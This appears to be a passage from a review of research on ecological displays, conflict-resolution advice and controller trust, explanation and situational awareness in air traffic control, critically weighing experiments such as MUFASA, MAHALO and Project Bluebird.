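Proponents call this approach ecological interface design. The designer begins with a work domain analysis, which describes the limits that physics and the rules place on the work, regardless of who does it or in what order. Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts' and Novices' Decision-Making*, analysed conflict resolution on five levels. The top level contains the purposes of air traffic control, such as safety, the bottom level contains the shapes on the screen, and the levels between them link each shape to a purpose. For example, the screen shows an arc of forbidden headings because controllers need to know what counts as a conflict to keep aircraft separated and therefore safe.

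The display should remain useful in situations the designer did not foresee, because the analysis does not assume a particular user or method. In the earlier example of aircraft A and B, an advisory to turn A right by 10° is useless if a thunderstorm is on the right. A solution space diagram marks the forbidden headings and speeds around the aircraft's velocity arrow, so the controller can also see that a left turn of about 15° would work.

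A second argument for these displays is that they keep controllers involved in the decision. Bakker, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Visual Interface*, argue that people are poorly suited to accepting or rejecting single computer-generated solutions, because working out the reason for each one interrupts their work. Klomp, Borst and colleagues (2014), in *Ecological interface design*, start from the consensus that controllers must take an active part in decisions and keep final responsibility for safety. Their display therefore shows "go" and "no go" areas for a new waypoint and leaves the choice to the controller.

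Seeing the limits should also help people check a machine's advice without knowing how the machine works. *Design and Evaluation Study of Visual Analytics Decision Support Tools* (Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the solution space diagram improved the diagnosis of faulty advice in an earlier experiment at Delft University of Technology. The MAHALO project later used the diagram alongside machine advice. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices*, Borst, Visser and colleagues (2016) expected that training with a display of the problem's underlying structure might also give beginners a deeper understanding of the problem.

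### Clutter and the temptation to cut it fine

Displays that show the limits of a traffic problem can become cluttered. Zohrevandi and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which adding information to the solution space diagram increased both clutter and workload. Their own first prototype became cluttered when several urgent conflicts between climbing and descending aircraft occurred together, which is when a controller would most need it. When a diagram is drawn for one aircraft, the controller may also struggle to tell which other aircraft causes a forbidden area, which Van Paassen (2013) describes as a known problem in *Visualization of Pairwise Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control*.

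Critics also worry that people who can see exactly where the limit is will work close to it. Bakker and colleagues call this boundary-seeking behaviour and note that earlier aviation experiments with ecological displays found it too. Experienced controllers tend to keep some distance from the limit because they often have to revise their plans.

How much a smaller margin matters depends on what can go wrong. If aircraft A turns right by 7° instead of 10°, it passes B at 5.4 nautical miles instead of 6.9. If A flies 40 nautical miles on the new heading and then returns to its route at the same angle, the 7° turn adds 0.6 nautical miles to the flight and the 10° turn adds 1.2, so the smaller turn saves less than five seconds. But the 10° turn can wait almost two minutes and still keep the aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, while the 7° turn must begin within about 40 seconds, and one missed radio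 call could use up most of that time.

A smaller margin therefore improves efficiency only if it still covers the likely errors in wind, speed and pilots' response times. A simulator in which aircraft respond at once and the wind never changes leaves out most of those errors, so participants can cut margins there without consequences.

### Two Delft displays of the same conflict

Displays based on the same calculation can still lead people to act differently. *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* (Lyu, Borst and colleagues, 2025) compared the solution space diagram with the Highly Interactive Problem Solver, which marks conflict zones on the map. Participants used both displays in low and high traffic.

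With the Highly Interactive Problem Solver, participants responded faster, gave fewer commands and left smaller safety margins, particularly in low traffic. They rated the solution space diagram more favourably, but their actions varied more when they used it. The margins may have been smaller with the Problem Solver because its map shows how far a path must move to clear a zone, so participants could choose a path just outside it. Actions may have varied more with the diagram because it shows many combinations of heading and speed at once, so different people can pick different ones.

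Fewer commands mean less radio work, which is a benefit if the solutions are equally safe. The smaller margins are less clearly a benefit. In low traffic there is usually room for a wider turn, so a tight solution gains little and leaves the controller less time to correct a mistake. Reducing separation from 10 nautical miles to 8 would hardly matter, but reducing it from 7 to 5.2 might. The average change in margin therefore matters less than how often the margin became too small to absorb an ordinary delay.

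Ecological displays are meant to let controllers follow their own strategies, and different solutions can be equally good, so more variation in people's actions does not necessarily mean worse control. Variation becomes a problem when a planner or a colleague taking over the sector cannot anticipate what the executive controller will do.

Participants preferred the diagram but were slower with it, which is a reason not to choose a display by opinion alone. The results that Lyu and colleagues summarise cover performance and preference, and do not establish whether either display reduced workload or improved situational awareness. Lyu and colleagues think that success in very complex traffic may depend less on particular visual elements than on how well people adapt the way they make decisions.

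### A clock for conflicts

Both Delft displays deal mainly with headings and speeds, but controllers often prefer to resolve a conflict by changing an aircraft's flight level. They also find conflicts between climbing and descending aircraft the hardest. A radar screen shows the horizontal picture, so controllers have to work out the vertical one in their heads. Zohrevandi's (2022) doctoral thesis from Linköping University in Sweden, *Real-Time Visual Analytics Interfaces to Strengthen Human-Automation Collaboration*, addresses this gap. Zohrevandi argues that existing software warns of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead but does not help controllers choose how to resolve them.

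Zohrevandi designed four interfaces and evaluated two of them in experiments with controllers and students. Both add a circular graph of time and altitude to the radar screen. In ATL-Viz, time runs around the circle like a clock, and three o'clock marks the moment a pair of aircraft loses separation. Distance from the centre shows altitude. RAD-Viz swaps the two, so time runs outwards and the outer edge marks the loss of separation.

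On both graphs, each aircraft in a conflict has a small round symbol. Its outer ring shows which headings would leave the conflict unresolved and which would create a new one. Its inner part shows which rates of climb and descent would leave the conflict unresolved, but not which would create a new one. A controller can compare the options for several conflicts at once and carry out the chosen option directly on the symbol.

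Zohrevandi and colleagues tested the graphs with 14 licensed controllers, who had 19.5 years of experience on average. Seven used ATL-Viz and seven used RAD-Viz. Everyone also used a conventional display, which combined a radar screen with a chart of the time and distance to each loss of separation. In the first part, the controllers answered ten questions about a sample traffic situation, once with each display. They had to say, for example, at which level two aircraft would lose separation, or which aircraft needed the largest turn. Zohrevandi and colleagues later repeated the experiment with students who knew nothing about air traffic control. The table gives the median results for all ten questions:

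| Participants and new display | Time, new display | Time, conventional display | Errors, new display | Errors, conventional display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 controllers, ATL-Viz | 262 s | 547 s | 0 | 4 |
| 7 controllers, RAD-Viz | 453 s | 652 s | 1 | 3 |
| 20 students, ATL-Viz | 289 s | 457 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| 18 students, RAD-Viz | 265 s | 498 s | 1 | 4 |

All these differences between new and conventional displays were statistically significant, except the controllers' time with RAD-Viz (p = 0.063). Like awareness probes, these questions have correct answers, but participants answered them while looking at the display and with no traffic to control. The scores therefore measure how readable the display is, not whether someone handling a sector would notice the same facts.

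Some of the questions also favoured the new displays. The symbols show directly how far each aircraft must turn, while users of the conventional display had to estimate it. Controllers answered faster with the conventional chart when asked which pair would lose separation first, a question that suited that chart. The researchers describe randomising the order of scenarios in the second part of the experiment but do not mention randomising the order of displays for the questions, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

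In the second part, controllers resolved five conflicts in simulated traffic with 10 or 17 aircraft. With ATL-Viz, they began to interact with the most urgent conflict after a median of 5 seconds in the lighter traffic and 7 in the heavier, compared with 18 and 22 on the conventional display. RAD-Viz produced a similar change. Faster interaction does not necessarily mean that they noticed the conflict earlier, because moving the mouse over a symbol counted as interaction. The new displays required this to reveal details, whereas controllers can study a conflict on a conventional display without touching the mouse.

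The controllers did not resolve conflicts significantly faster with either new display. Their workload ratings, given after each run on a scale from 1 to 100, did not differ significantly either. Zohrevandi and colleagues conclude that the new displays added no workload, but the experiment was too small to show this. If individual changes varied as much as in the earlier NASA-TLX example, an experiment with seven controllers could reliably detect only a change of about 19 points or more.

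The paper does not report how far apart the aircraft passed, so the experiment cannot show whether the new displays led controllers to keep aircraft farther apart or let them pass closer together. Conditions were also far from those of a control centre. Because of the pandemic, the controllers trained with a 20-minute video and ran the program unsupervised on their own computers. The simulation had no wind, and aircraft changed speed only when the controllers ordered it.

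Controllers using ATL-Viz generally dealt with the most urgent conflicts first. Four of the seven using RAD-Viz did not, although three of those four had done so on the conventional display. Some approach controllers found RAD-Viz unnatural because a longer line from the centre meant less time left. This result complicates the objection about clutter, because RAD-Viz spreads urgent conflicts further apart while ATL-Viz crowds them together. A familiar way of showing time may have helped more than the extra space, at least with five conflicts on the screen.

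### Did students gain as much as controllers?

The results of the student experiment describe people who learned the task fairly quickly, because the researchers removed seven of the original 45 participants for being unusually slow.

The remaining 38 students made decisions faster with the new displays for several of the five conflicts and finished all of them sooner. On the conventional display, 12 students tried to move on to the next scenario before solving the least urgent conflict. None of the 12 tried to skip a conflict with the new displays, although one other student did once with ATL-Viz. This is the best evidence in either experiment that the graphs help people notice problems while traffic is moving. The students' workload ratings, like the controllers', did not differ significantly between displays.

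Zohrevandi and colleagues conclude that the benefits came more from the visual design than from the users' expertise. The question results fit this conclusion well, since both groups made fewer errors with the new displays. The simulation gives it less support, because students solved conflicts faster with the graphs but controllers were not measurably faster. The groups were so small that a real improvement among controllers might have gone unnoticed. Another possible explanation is that people with nearly 20 years of experience already decide about as fast as they think wise.

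Students generally finished the conflicts sooner than controllers did, but speed alone is a poor measure of performance. Controllers made fewer errors than students on the ATL-Viz questions, and those using RAD-Viz studied the symbols more than twice as long as students did. They may have been comparing alternatives, and the extra time could have produced better solutions, but the solutions were not scored for quality, so this is unknown.

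### Merging arrivals at Schiphol

Bakker and colleagues tested a new ecological display for the small sector south of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where controllers must merge arrivals from several directions over a single point and get them down to flight level 70 (about 7,000 feet) in time. Aircraft that arrive too high are a common cause of recorded workload problems there. On the display, an arc around the merging point shows the latest place a selected aircraft can begin its descent. Other elements show which paths would fit it between the aircraft ahead and behind, and what would happen if it flew faster or slower.

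Two working controllers tried the display and liked most of it, especially the help with merging and separation. Both worried about clutter and saw little use for a line showing how one aircraft moves relative to another.

Eight other people, who had completed a five-day course in air traffic control but did not work as controllers, took part in the measured experiment. Bakker and colleagues could not recruit many professionals, and also expected them to rely more on experience than on the display. They told the participants to use the display rather than any prior experience. Each person handled four 12-minute scenarios twice, once with the new display and once with a copy of the current one.

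Aircraft reached the merging point more than 1,000 feet too high 13 times with the current display and once with the new one. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the four scenarios, but the pattern makes sense because participants found the new display's descent arc easy to understand and needed no extra training for it. The arc shows one important piece of information as a single line, which may be why it worked better than the rest of the display.

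The other benefits were small or absent. In the two hard scenarios, the eight participants gave 401 and 357 commands in total with the current display and 382 and 343 with the new one, a difference that chance could easily explain. They selected aircraft about 50 per cent more often with the new display, because it showed details only for selected aircraft. They rated their workload every minute, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the displays. In the scenario where an aircraft appeared unexpectedly near the sector boundary, the median rating was higher with the new display, and one participant had no time to use the tools.

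The researchers point out that some participants using the current display rated their workload low partly because they did not know what was coming. They felt that everything was under control when they had already set up conflicts that would occur after the 12 minutes ended. People with the new display could see such conflicts and started solving them, which takes effort. A higher workload rating can therefore accompany better awareness, but the experiment did not measure awareness, so it cannot separate this effect from the burden of reading a crowded screen.

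The results on separation are mixed as well. Participants lost separation four times with the current display, once coming within 0.28 nautical miles, and twice with the new one. These numbers are too small to show an improvement. Some warnings with the new display occurred because participants could see where separation would be lost and chose to wait longer before acting. One said that the display "gives me more confidence to do it tighter". That confidence was partly justified in the simulator, where aircraft obeyed immediately and the wind was constant. In real operations, waiting longer would leave less time to deal with a slow readback or an unexpected gust.

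### Where the evidence is strongest and weakest

The case for these displays is strongest for novices reading a display or solving a few conflicts in simplified traffic. Zohrevandi and colleagues leave to future work whether students still do better once the display is gone. Someone who solves conflicts well only while the screen shows the forbidden headings has not gained the understanding that proponents hope for, and could struggle if the display fails.

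The measured benefit for licensed controllers is that they answer questions about conflicts better and sometimes faster. The 14 controllers in Zohrevandi's experiment did not solve conflicts measurably faster or report less workload. The Schiphol experiment, published in 2026, adds only the opinions of two working controllers. Zou and colleagues think solution space displays support controllers effectively, but acknowledge that the displays do not necessarily make operations more efficient and often fail to produce the best solution. Maastricht has used such a display in operations since 2024, which suggests that controllers can work with one but does not show that it lowers workload or improves safety.

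Lyu and colleagues found the clearest differences between displays in low traffic, when people have time to use the extra information. Evidence from high traffic is weaker and less consistent. Zohrevandi and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which the solution space diagram reduced workload, especially in dense traffic, but some of the Schiphol participants were too busy to use their display when it might have helped most. Zohrevandi's own high-traffic scenario had seven more aircraft than the easy one but the same five conflicts, so it hardly tested whether the graphs remain readable with more conflicts.

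Bakker and colleagues recommend that the next experiment use professional controllers, more training, realistic wind, departing and crossing traffic, and runs of about an hour. If the experiment also included awareness probes and recorded how closely aircraft pass, it could show whether controllers who see the limits more clearly stay further from them or work closer to them.

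## Does it matter more that advice is explained or that the controller agrees with it?

Designers who explain an algorithm or display the traffic problem assume that controllers will use advice better if they can see more. Some researchers instead think controllers accept advice mainly because it matches what they would have done anyway, and want reasons mostly when it does not. Two European projects, MUFASA and MAHALO, tested this in simulators. How closely the advice matched the controller's own choice affected responses in both, though not always in the expected direction. The amount of information had no clear effect of its own, and neither factor reliably changed workload.

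### Advice that matches the controller's own plan

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis from Delft, defines conformance as how closely a tool's solution and apparent reasoning match the controller's own. Controllers cannot see the tool's real reasoning, so they infer it from the solution. If a tool turns aircraft A behind aircraft B, and the controller was about to do the same, the controller will probably assume that the tool's reasoning matched theirs too, in which case no explanation is needed.

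Westin proposed fitting advice to the individual controller, partly in response to tools that controllers had rejected or used reluctantly. EUROCONTROL's CORA, for instance, offered a ranked list of solutions based on controllers' rules of thumb, but its designers had fitted it to controllers as a group. Controllers in small trials liked it overall, but often doubted whether a solution would work and spent a lot of time searching the list for one they preferred. Controllers in Lisbon favoured turns, while those in Malmö favoured changes of level.

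Controllers can have good reasons to resolve the same conflict differently. Turning one aircraft behind the other needs less monitoring, while turning both slightly shares the detour more fairly, and no rule determines which matters more.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, name the four combinations of conformance and transparency. Matching advice is "perfect" if the controller understands the reason and "confusing" if not. Advice that does not match is "peculiar" with a reason and "stupid" without one. If the hypothesis is correct, an explanation should add little to matching advice and much more to advice that differs.

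### MUFASA: controllers advised by themselves

It is hard to build a tool that solves conflicts exactly as a particular controller would, so the MUFASA researchers used recordings of human solutions instead. Sixteen people from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part, most of them en-route controllers, with an average of two and a half years' experience. In the first week they solved conflicts by hand in short traffic scenes, using a version of the solution space diagram. The researchers rotated each scene and renamed its waypoints so that everyone met the same conflict four times without noticing. In the fourth week they worked through the scenes again with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different solution to the same conflict.

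The controllers accepted 192 of 256 replays of their own solutions (75.0 per cent) and 145 of 256 replays of a colleague's (56.6 per cent), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005). They also gave their own solutions higher agreement ratings and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. Their ratings of scene difficulty did not differ significantly. Each rating covered a whole scene, so it could easily have missed a small reduction in difficulty from one advisory, but the result does not support the idea that matching advice makes the work easier.

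Busy traffic raised acceptance almost as much as a match did. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in the more complex scenes and 57.0 per cent in the simpler ones. Westin suspects controllers under time pressure did not evaluate the advice fully, in which case a high acceptance rate can be a warning sign. In some runs, an advisory the controller ignored expired, while in others the software carried it out after 15 seconds. The researchers found no difference between these settings and combined the results.

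Accepting advice also carried little risk, because the researchers had told participants that each advisory would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. The experiment therefore shows which safe solutions participants preferred, but not whether they would have caught an unsafe one.

The controllers rejected 64 of their own solutions, or 61 according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a web page about the follow-up project. To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, the same right-angle conflict four times in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Whether the controllers were consistent depended on how their solutions were defined. Ten solved the conflict the same way every time by at least one of four definitions, such as always moving the first aircraft they chose so that it passed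 behind the other. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller may therefore have a stable style but vary the details, and a replay of one solution can look wrong a few weeks later.

The follow-up reproduced the original effect only weakly. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's style. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20, whatever the style, and some said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. For these experiments the researchers had built the advice from each person's general pattern instead of replaying exact solutions, so the advice may have matched their styles less closely.

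The trainees also compared two versions of the solution space diagram, the fuller of which shows an aircraft's whole range of speeds at once. They felt the fuller version made the reason for a solution much easier to understand, but they did not accept significantly more advice with it.

Experienced controllers rated the same solutions as safer and more like their own when told that a human controller had produced them than when told that automation had. Only four people provided usable data, so this is only a hint that controllers' feeling of agreement can depend on where they think the advice came from, as well as on the turn it proposes.

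### MAHALO: three kinds of advice and three displays

MAHALO used models to generate the advice and varied how much information came with it. Westin, Borst and colleagues (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*) recruited 34 controllers, excluded two with faulty data, and analysed data from 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. These controllers were much more experienced than the Shannon group, averaging 21.3 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

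Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, with each of six scenes appearing six times. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that did the routine work and, once in each run, proposed a turn for one of two converging aircraft. The controllers could accept the turn, alter its angle, reverse its direction or change the aircraft's level. Only the Swedish group could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft. The simulation then paused while the controllers rated how much they agreed with the advice, how closely it resembled their own solution and how well they understood it. They rated their workload at the end of each run.

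The advice came from three sources:

- A personal model reproduced the pattern in that controller's own solutions.
- A group model, a neural network, learned from the solutions of many controllers.
- An optimised model ignored controllers' preferences and tried to keep the aircraft separated with the smallest detour. It used reinforcement learning to adjust an existing algorithm in which aircraft repel one another like electric charges.

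The simplest display showed the advised heading as a line. The second added the solution space diagram, and the third also added text describing the solution and its target separation. Each controller received all nine combinations in two of the scenes, for a total of 18 runs. The researchers expected controllers to respond better to the advice when they had more information.

The kind of advice did affect agreement, but the best kind changed from one test to the next:

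| Site and angle between the aircraft | Separation planned by the optimised advice | Advice with higher agreement | Advice with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 nautical miles | No significant overall difference | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised | Group |
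| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group | Optimised |

In the first Italian scene, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the advice from their personal models. They changed the optimised advice's planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. This still fits the idea that people favour advice they recognise as their own style, but it means the personal models had not captured that style. In Sweden the personal advice did better, and in one scene controllers responded to it significantly faster than to the group advice.

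### What the extra information did

The amount of information had no significant main effect on any measure, perhaps partly because the controllers already understood the advice. In both Swedish scenes, when the display showed only a line, the middle half of the ratings for understanding personal advice lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale, so an explanation had little room to raise them.

The researchers could separate the effect of the information from the effect of the advice only for agreement, workload, response time and changes to the planned separation. For acceptance, similarity and understanding, they compared all nine combinations at once, which cannot isolate either effect. With 18 and 14 people, they could also have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the extra information.

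Workload differed only in the second Italian scene, where it varied with the kind of advice (p = 0.044) and rose as the advice became less personal. The largest gap, between personal and optimised advice, was not significant on its own (p = 0.072). The researchers ran 12 tests on workload across the two sites, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 46 per cent of the time. The results therefore provide very little evidence that personal advice reduced workload, and none that the explanations did.

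More detail sometimes lowered agreement. In the second Italian scene, agreement with the group advice rose as the display became more informative, while agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell. Westin and colleagues think the planned separation explains this. A line on the radar shows which way an aircraft will turn, but a controller who usually leaves 9 nautical miles may not notice that the turn leaves only 6.6 until text gives the figure.

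The researchers split each group in half by how close a controller's usual separation was to the one in the optimised advice. In the second Italian scene with the full text, the closer half typically left the planned separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. In the first Italian scene, when controllers saw only the line, the half whose usual separation was further from the advice agreed with it more than the closer half did (p = 0.031). With the text, the order reversed, although the new difference was not significant (p = 0.094). This pattern is consistent with the text revealing a mismatch that the line had hidden.

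This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a search through many comparisons. Seven measures, three displays, two scenes and two sites give 84 possible tests. About four would be significant by chance, and the researchers report 11. Also, if detail only exposes mismatches, it should not have reduced agreement with personal advice, unless that advice was not very personal.

### How personal was the personal advice?

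There is good reason to doubt that the "personal" advice reflected how each controller solved conflicts. The researchers had intended to train a separate neural network for each controller, but 36 solutions per person were too few for stable learning. They instead built the personal models by looking for patterns in each controller's six solutions to each conflict. A few controllers solved a conflict the same way every time, but most varied the aircraft they moved, the direction of the turn or the separation they achieved, so the "personal" solution was often one of several that the controller had used.

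The optimised advice was also quite different at the two sites. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the scene, with a turn of about 15° and fairly tight separation. In Sweden it came after 96 to 114 seconds, later than most personal advice, and left more than 10 nautical miles of separation. A Swedish controller who disliked it may have objected to the wide detour, the late timing or both. The comparison between sites is therefore weak evidence of whether controllers in general accept optimised solutions.

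Every advisory moved only one aircraft, so controllers who prefer to turn both a little could not have received advice in their own style. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's official summary, warns that such advice may push controllers towards one kind of solution. The advice also adds a task, since a controller who has a plan must compare it with the tool's.

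The scenes were a weak test of explanation in particular, because controllers are most likely to need reasons in an unfamiliar situation. Each scene lasted a few minutes and contained one conflict between two aircraft at the same level, with no radio calls. By the end, a controller had seen each of the two conflicts up to 15 times, counting the manual runs. MAHALO gives fairly good evidence that people don't need much explanation of a simple turn, but almost no evidence about harder cases.

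### When do controllers want an explanation?

Fennedy and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years' experience. Only three held ratings for area control, which covers en-route traffic. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system proposes to turn one aircraft and change the level of another. They then said which of 11 goals they might have at that moment would make them want an explanation.

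| Goal | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Write a report about the action taken | 8 of 8 |
| Justify the action to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learn from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Find out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Settle a disagreement with the AI | 4 of 8 |
| Improve the advice slightly | 4 of 8 |
| Weigh the effects on another sector | 4 of 8 |
| Act on advice they already agreed with | 1 of 8, and only on request |

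The controllers also wanted reasons when they were concerned about safety or when the system seemed to favour one aircraft over another. When they simply doubted whether to trust a new system, five of the eight thought an explanation was unnecessary. One pointed out that someone who distrusts a system will distrust its explanations too.

The answers about agreement support the conformance hypothesis, but those about disagreement support it only partly. Four of the eight participants wanted an explanation when the advice differed from their plan, and more should have if explanation mattered most in those cases. Some said they had no use for the reasons once they had rejected an advisory, and that reading them would take time. Others thought a reason could change their minds completely, since the system might have noticed something they had missed.

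The unanimous answer about reports is weaker evidence than it seems. Controllers ranked reports and talks with supervisors as the least important of the 11 goals and safety as the most important, although the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. For reports, several wanted help defending their own decision, such as a playback of the traffic or a reference to the relevant rule. One said that an AI could write the report "in a way that protects me". Such help would be useful, but it would not explain how the AI reached its advice.

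For live traffic, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft. They wanted key words instead of full sentences, and the option to switch explanations off. One controller thought explanations should come at least two or three minutes before a conflict alert. Fuller explanations could wait for radar playback after the shift. These preferences match the ARTIMATION experts' choice of the plain solution for quick decisions. However, they are opinions about an imagined system, and only a trial could show whether controllers would press the button when they needed to.

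The most recent study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), reports early findings from Project Bluebird, a British partnership that includes the air traffic service provider NATS. Controllers thought aloud while watching two agents run a simulated sector, instead of having to imagine them. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one clearance at a time, while the other, Falcon, optimises the plans of several aircraft together. The display marked the traffic that had influenced each decision and, for Falcon, drew the planned paths.

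The controllers used this information to find fault. Hawk treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a threat, but they concluded that it "was never really relevant traffic" because the speed difference was only 12 knots. They also could not see why Hawk kept steering another flight that could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's display gave them more information but took more effort to interpret. After an agent had missed several chances to act early, one controller described a growing negativity towards it. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust even a transparent and safe agent if it does not work to their professional standards.

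Those standards differ from individual conformance because an agent could meet them without copying any one controller's habits. When controllers objected to unnecessary steering, they were judging the agent by what any competent colleague would do. The study is small and descriptive, and does not measure how much shared standards and personal taste each affected trust.

### What personal advice would cost

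A tool that copies a controller also copies the controller's weaknesses. If a controller habitually leaves 12 nautical miles between crossing aircraft, the tool will advise the same, and flights will keep making longer detours than necessary. It may also miss slow climbers if the controller tends to overlook them. Cocchioni and colleagues acknowledge that imitation could make the whole system less efficient, and recommend checking personalized advice against the usual performance targets.

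Copying controllers' own solutions would also defeat much of the purpose of an optimiser. A program can compare more aircraft over a longer period than a person can, so its most valuable advice will often be something the controller had not considered. The gains MUFASA measured from matching advice were higher acceptance, higher agreement and one second saved per advisory. Those gains would not necessarily improve traffic flow if the tool suggested only what controllers already intended to do.

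Advice tailored to each controller would create a different problem for colleagues. Westin notes that training deliberately makes controllers' working styles more alike so that each can follow what the other is doing. A tool that adapted to whoever was on duty might advise turning both aircraft before a handover and changing a level after it. For this reason, one controller in the Nanyang interviews saw no room for creativity in live operations and preferred solutions that colleagues would accept without discussion.

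Westin and colleagues suggested a compromise after the follow-up to MUFASA. A new tool would at first closely match each controller's own solutions, then move gradually towards better ones as trust grew. But that trust would rest on agreement. A controller who has accepted hundreds of familiar solutions has learned that the tool's solutions resemble their own, but not whether its unfamiliar ones are sound, and may have stopped checking by the time those appear. Westin's thesis warns that personalised systems can raise trust regardless of how well they perform.

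A more modest option is to let controllers adjust one preference. MAHALO's researchers consider the target separation the best candidate, since it influenced responses most. A controller could set 8 nautical miles, and the tool would look for the most efficient solution that maintains that separation. This needs far less data than a full model of someone's style, and a colleague taking over could see the setting. The setting would still need a lower limit, and the controller might have to change it in busy traffic.

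Thirteen of the project's 20 guidelines concern personalisation, and they go further than its results support. According to one, advice shaped by the group's preferences brings no added benefit, yet in one Swedish scene the group advice did much better than the optimised advice. Another recommends giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. That would avoid a conflict between two finished plans, but it could also discourage the controller from forming their own.

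### Should an explanation aim to win acceptance?

Many designers have hoped that explanations would make controllers accept more advice, but MAHALO's explanations did not. Its researchers came to think that explanations should instead be judged by whether they help a controller decide if a solution suits the situation. If an explanation shows that the planned separation is too small for the weather, the controller should reject or change the advice, so lower acceptance in that case is a success.

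Cocchioni and colleagues nevertheless conclude that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing "the right thing". The difficulty is that a controller cannot know this in advance. The nicknames in their grid also treat advice that matches the controller as right and advice that differs as strange, but agreement and soundness are separate questions:

| | The advice is sound | The advice is faulty |
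|---|---|---|
| It matches the controller's plan | The controller accepts it quickly and loses little by skipping the reasons | The tool confirms a mistake, and the controller is unlikely to ask for reasons |
| It differs from the controller's plan | Reasons may persuade the controller to adopt a better solution | Reasons may expose the fault, or make it look convincing |

MUFASA covered only sound advice, and MAHALO had no condition with deliberately faulty advice. The most dangerous combination is probably faulty advice that matches the controller's own faulty plan, because the Nanyang interviews suggest that hardly any controller would ask for an explanation of it. Briefly showing facts such as the expected separation and the nearest other aircraft with every piece of advice might help.

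Explanations can also mislead controllers when the advice differs from their own plan. Westin and colleagues cite research outside air traffic control in which good explanations increased trust but also concealed the system's errors. A fluent explanation of why a turn is efficient may distract a controller from the aircraft it leaves out. The Bluebird controllers had a better basis for judgement because the display showed which aircraft the agent had considered, so they could compare these with the traffic.

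Even a well-informed change does not always improve the advice. In the second Swedish scene with the full text, the controllers whose preferences were further from the optimised advice cut its planned separation of 10.5 nautical miles by a median of 3.24, to roughly 7. This shortened the detour and reduced the margin for error. These controllers rated their agreement with the original advice lower, but the analysis does not establish whether their own version was better. To find out, a trial would have to score the final solutions for safety and efficiency, and include some advice that is wrong.

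An explanation that serves this purpose would compare the advice with the controller's own alternative. Fennedy and colleagues recommend such contrastive explanations, and MAHALO's researchers name them as the next step. For aircraft A and B, it would be enough to show the miss distances for the advised right turn and the left turn the controller has in mind. The tool would first need to identify that left turn, which MAHALO's personal models could not reliably predict. The controller could supply it by trying the turn in a what-if probe, but this would take a few seconds and briefly draw attention away from the other traffic.

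## What happens to situational awareness when the system advises or acts?

A controller can catch a faulty advisory only by comparing it with the traffic, and the more a tool does, the less reason the controller has to track that traffic. In most experiments on this out-of-the-loop problem, people performed better while the automation worked. Many also coped worse when it failed, although most participants were students doing simplified tasks. Transparent automation has helped people judge individual proposals, but it has not reliably kept them aware of everything else.

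### How a controller drops out of the loop

Suppose a level 3 tool has put aircraft A on its present heading but holds the wrong level for aircraft B, so it does not predict the conflict between them. The problem then develops in four steps:

1. The controller did not choose or speak A's clearance, and so had no particular reason to look at the aircraft ahead of A.
2. The controller therefore remembers less about both aircraft, and may not know that they are at the same level.
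3. Nothing looks wrong at first, so the controller notices the convergence late.
4. Before choosing a turn, the controller has to find out what both aircraft are doing and which others are nearby.

Aircraft A and B will lose separation in 4.4 minutes. After just under two minutes, a 10° right turn by A will no longer be enough to prevent this. A controller who notices the conflict after 30 seconds has time to spare, but one who takes two minutes to notice it and another 30 seconds to rebuild their picture of the traffic must order a sharper turn and has less time to correct a misheard instruction.

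The second step depends on the generation effect, the tendency to remember what we have worked out for ourselves better than what we have only read or watched. A diligent supervisor who looks at every aircraft may therefore still know the traffic less well than someone who has been directing it.

Automation can cause three other problems that look similar from outside but need different remedies:

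| Problem | What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | The controller no longer has a good picture of the traffic | Wrong answers to awareness probes and a slow takeover after a failure |
| Complacency | The controller checks a usually reliable tool too seldom | Few looks at the aircraft before accepting an advisory |
| Fixation | One display holds the controller's attention | Missed events elsewhere in the sector |
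| Skill loss | The controller has had too little practice over the years | Poor manual solutions, even with full knowledge of the traffic |

A complacent controller may know where every aircraft is but not check an advisory against that knowledge. Some reduction in checking is sensible, because rechecking everything a very reliable tool does mostly wastes time. Skill loss is the hardest of the four to study, because a simulator run of an hour or two cannot show what happens over ten years.

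### Experiments with aids that fail

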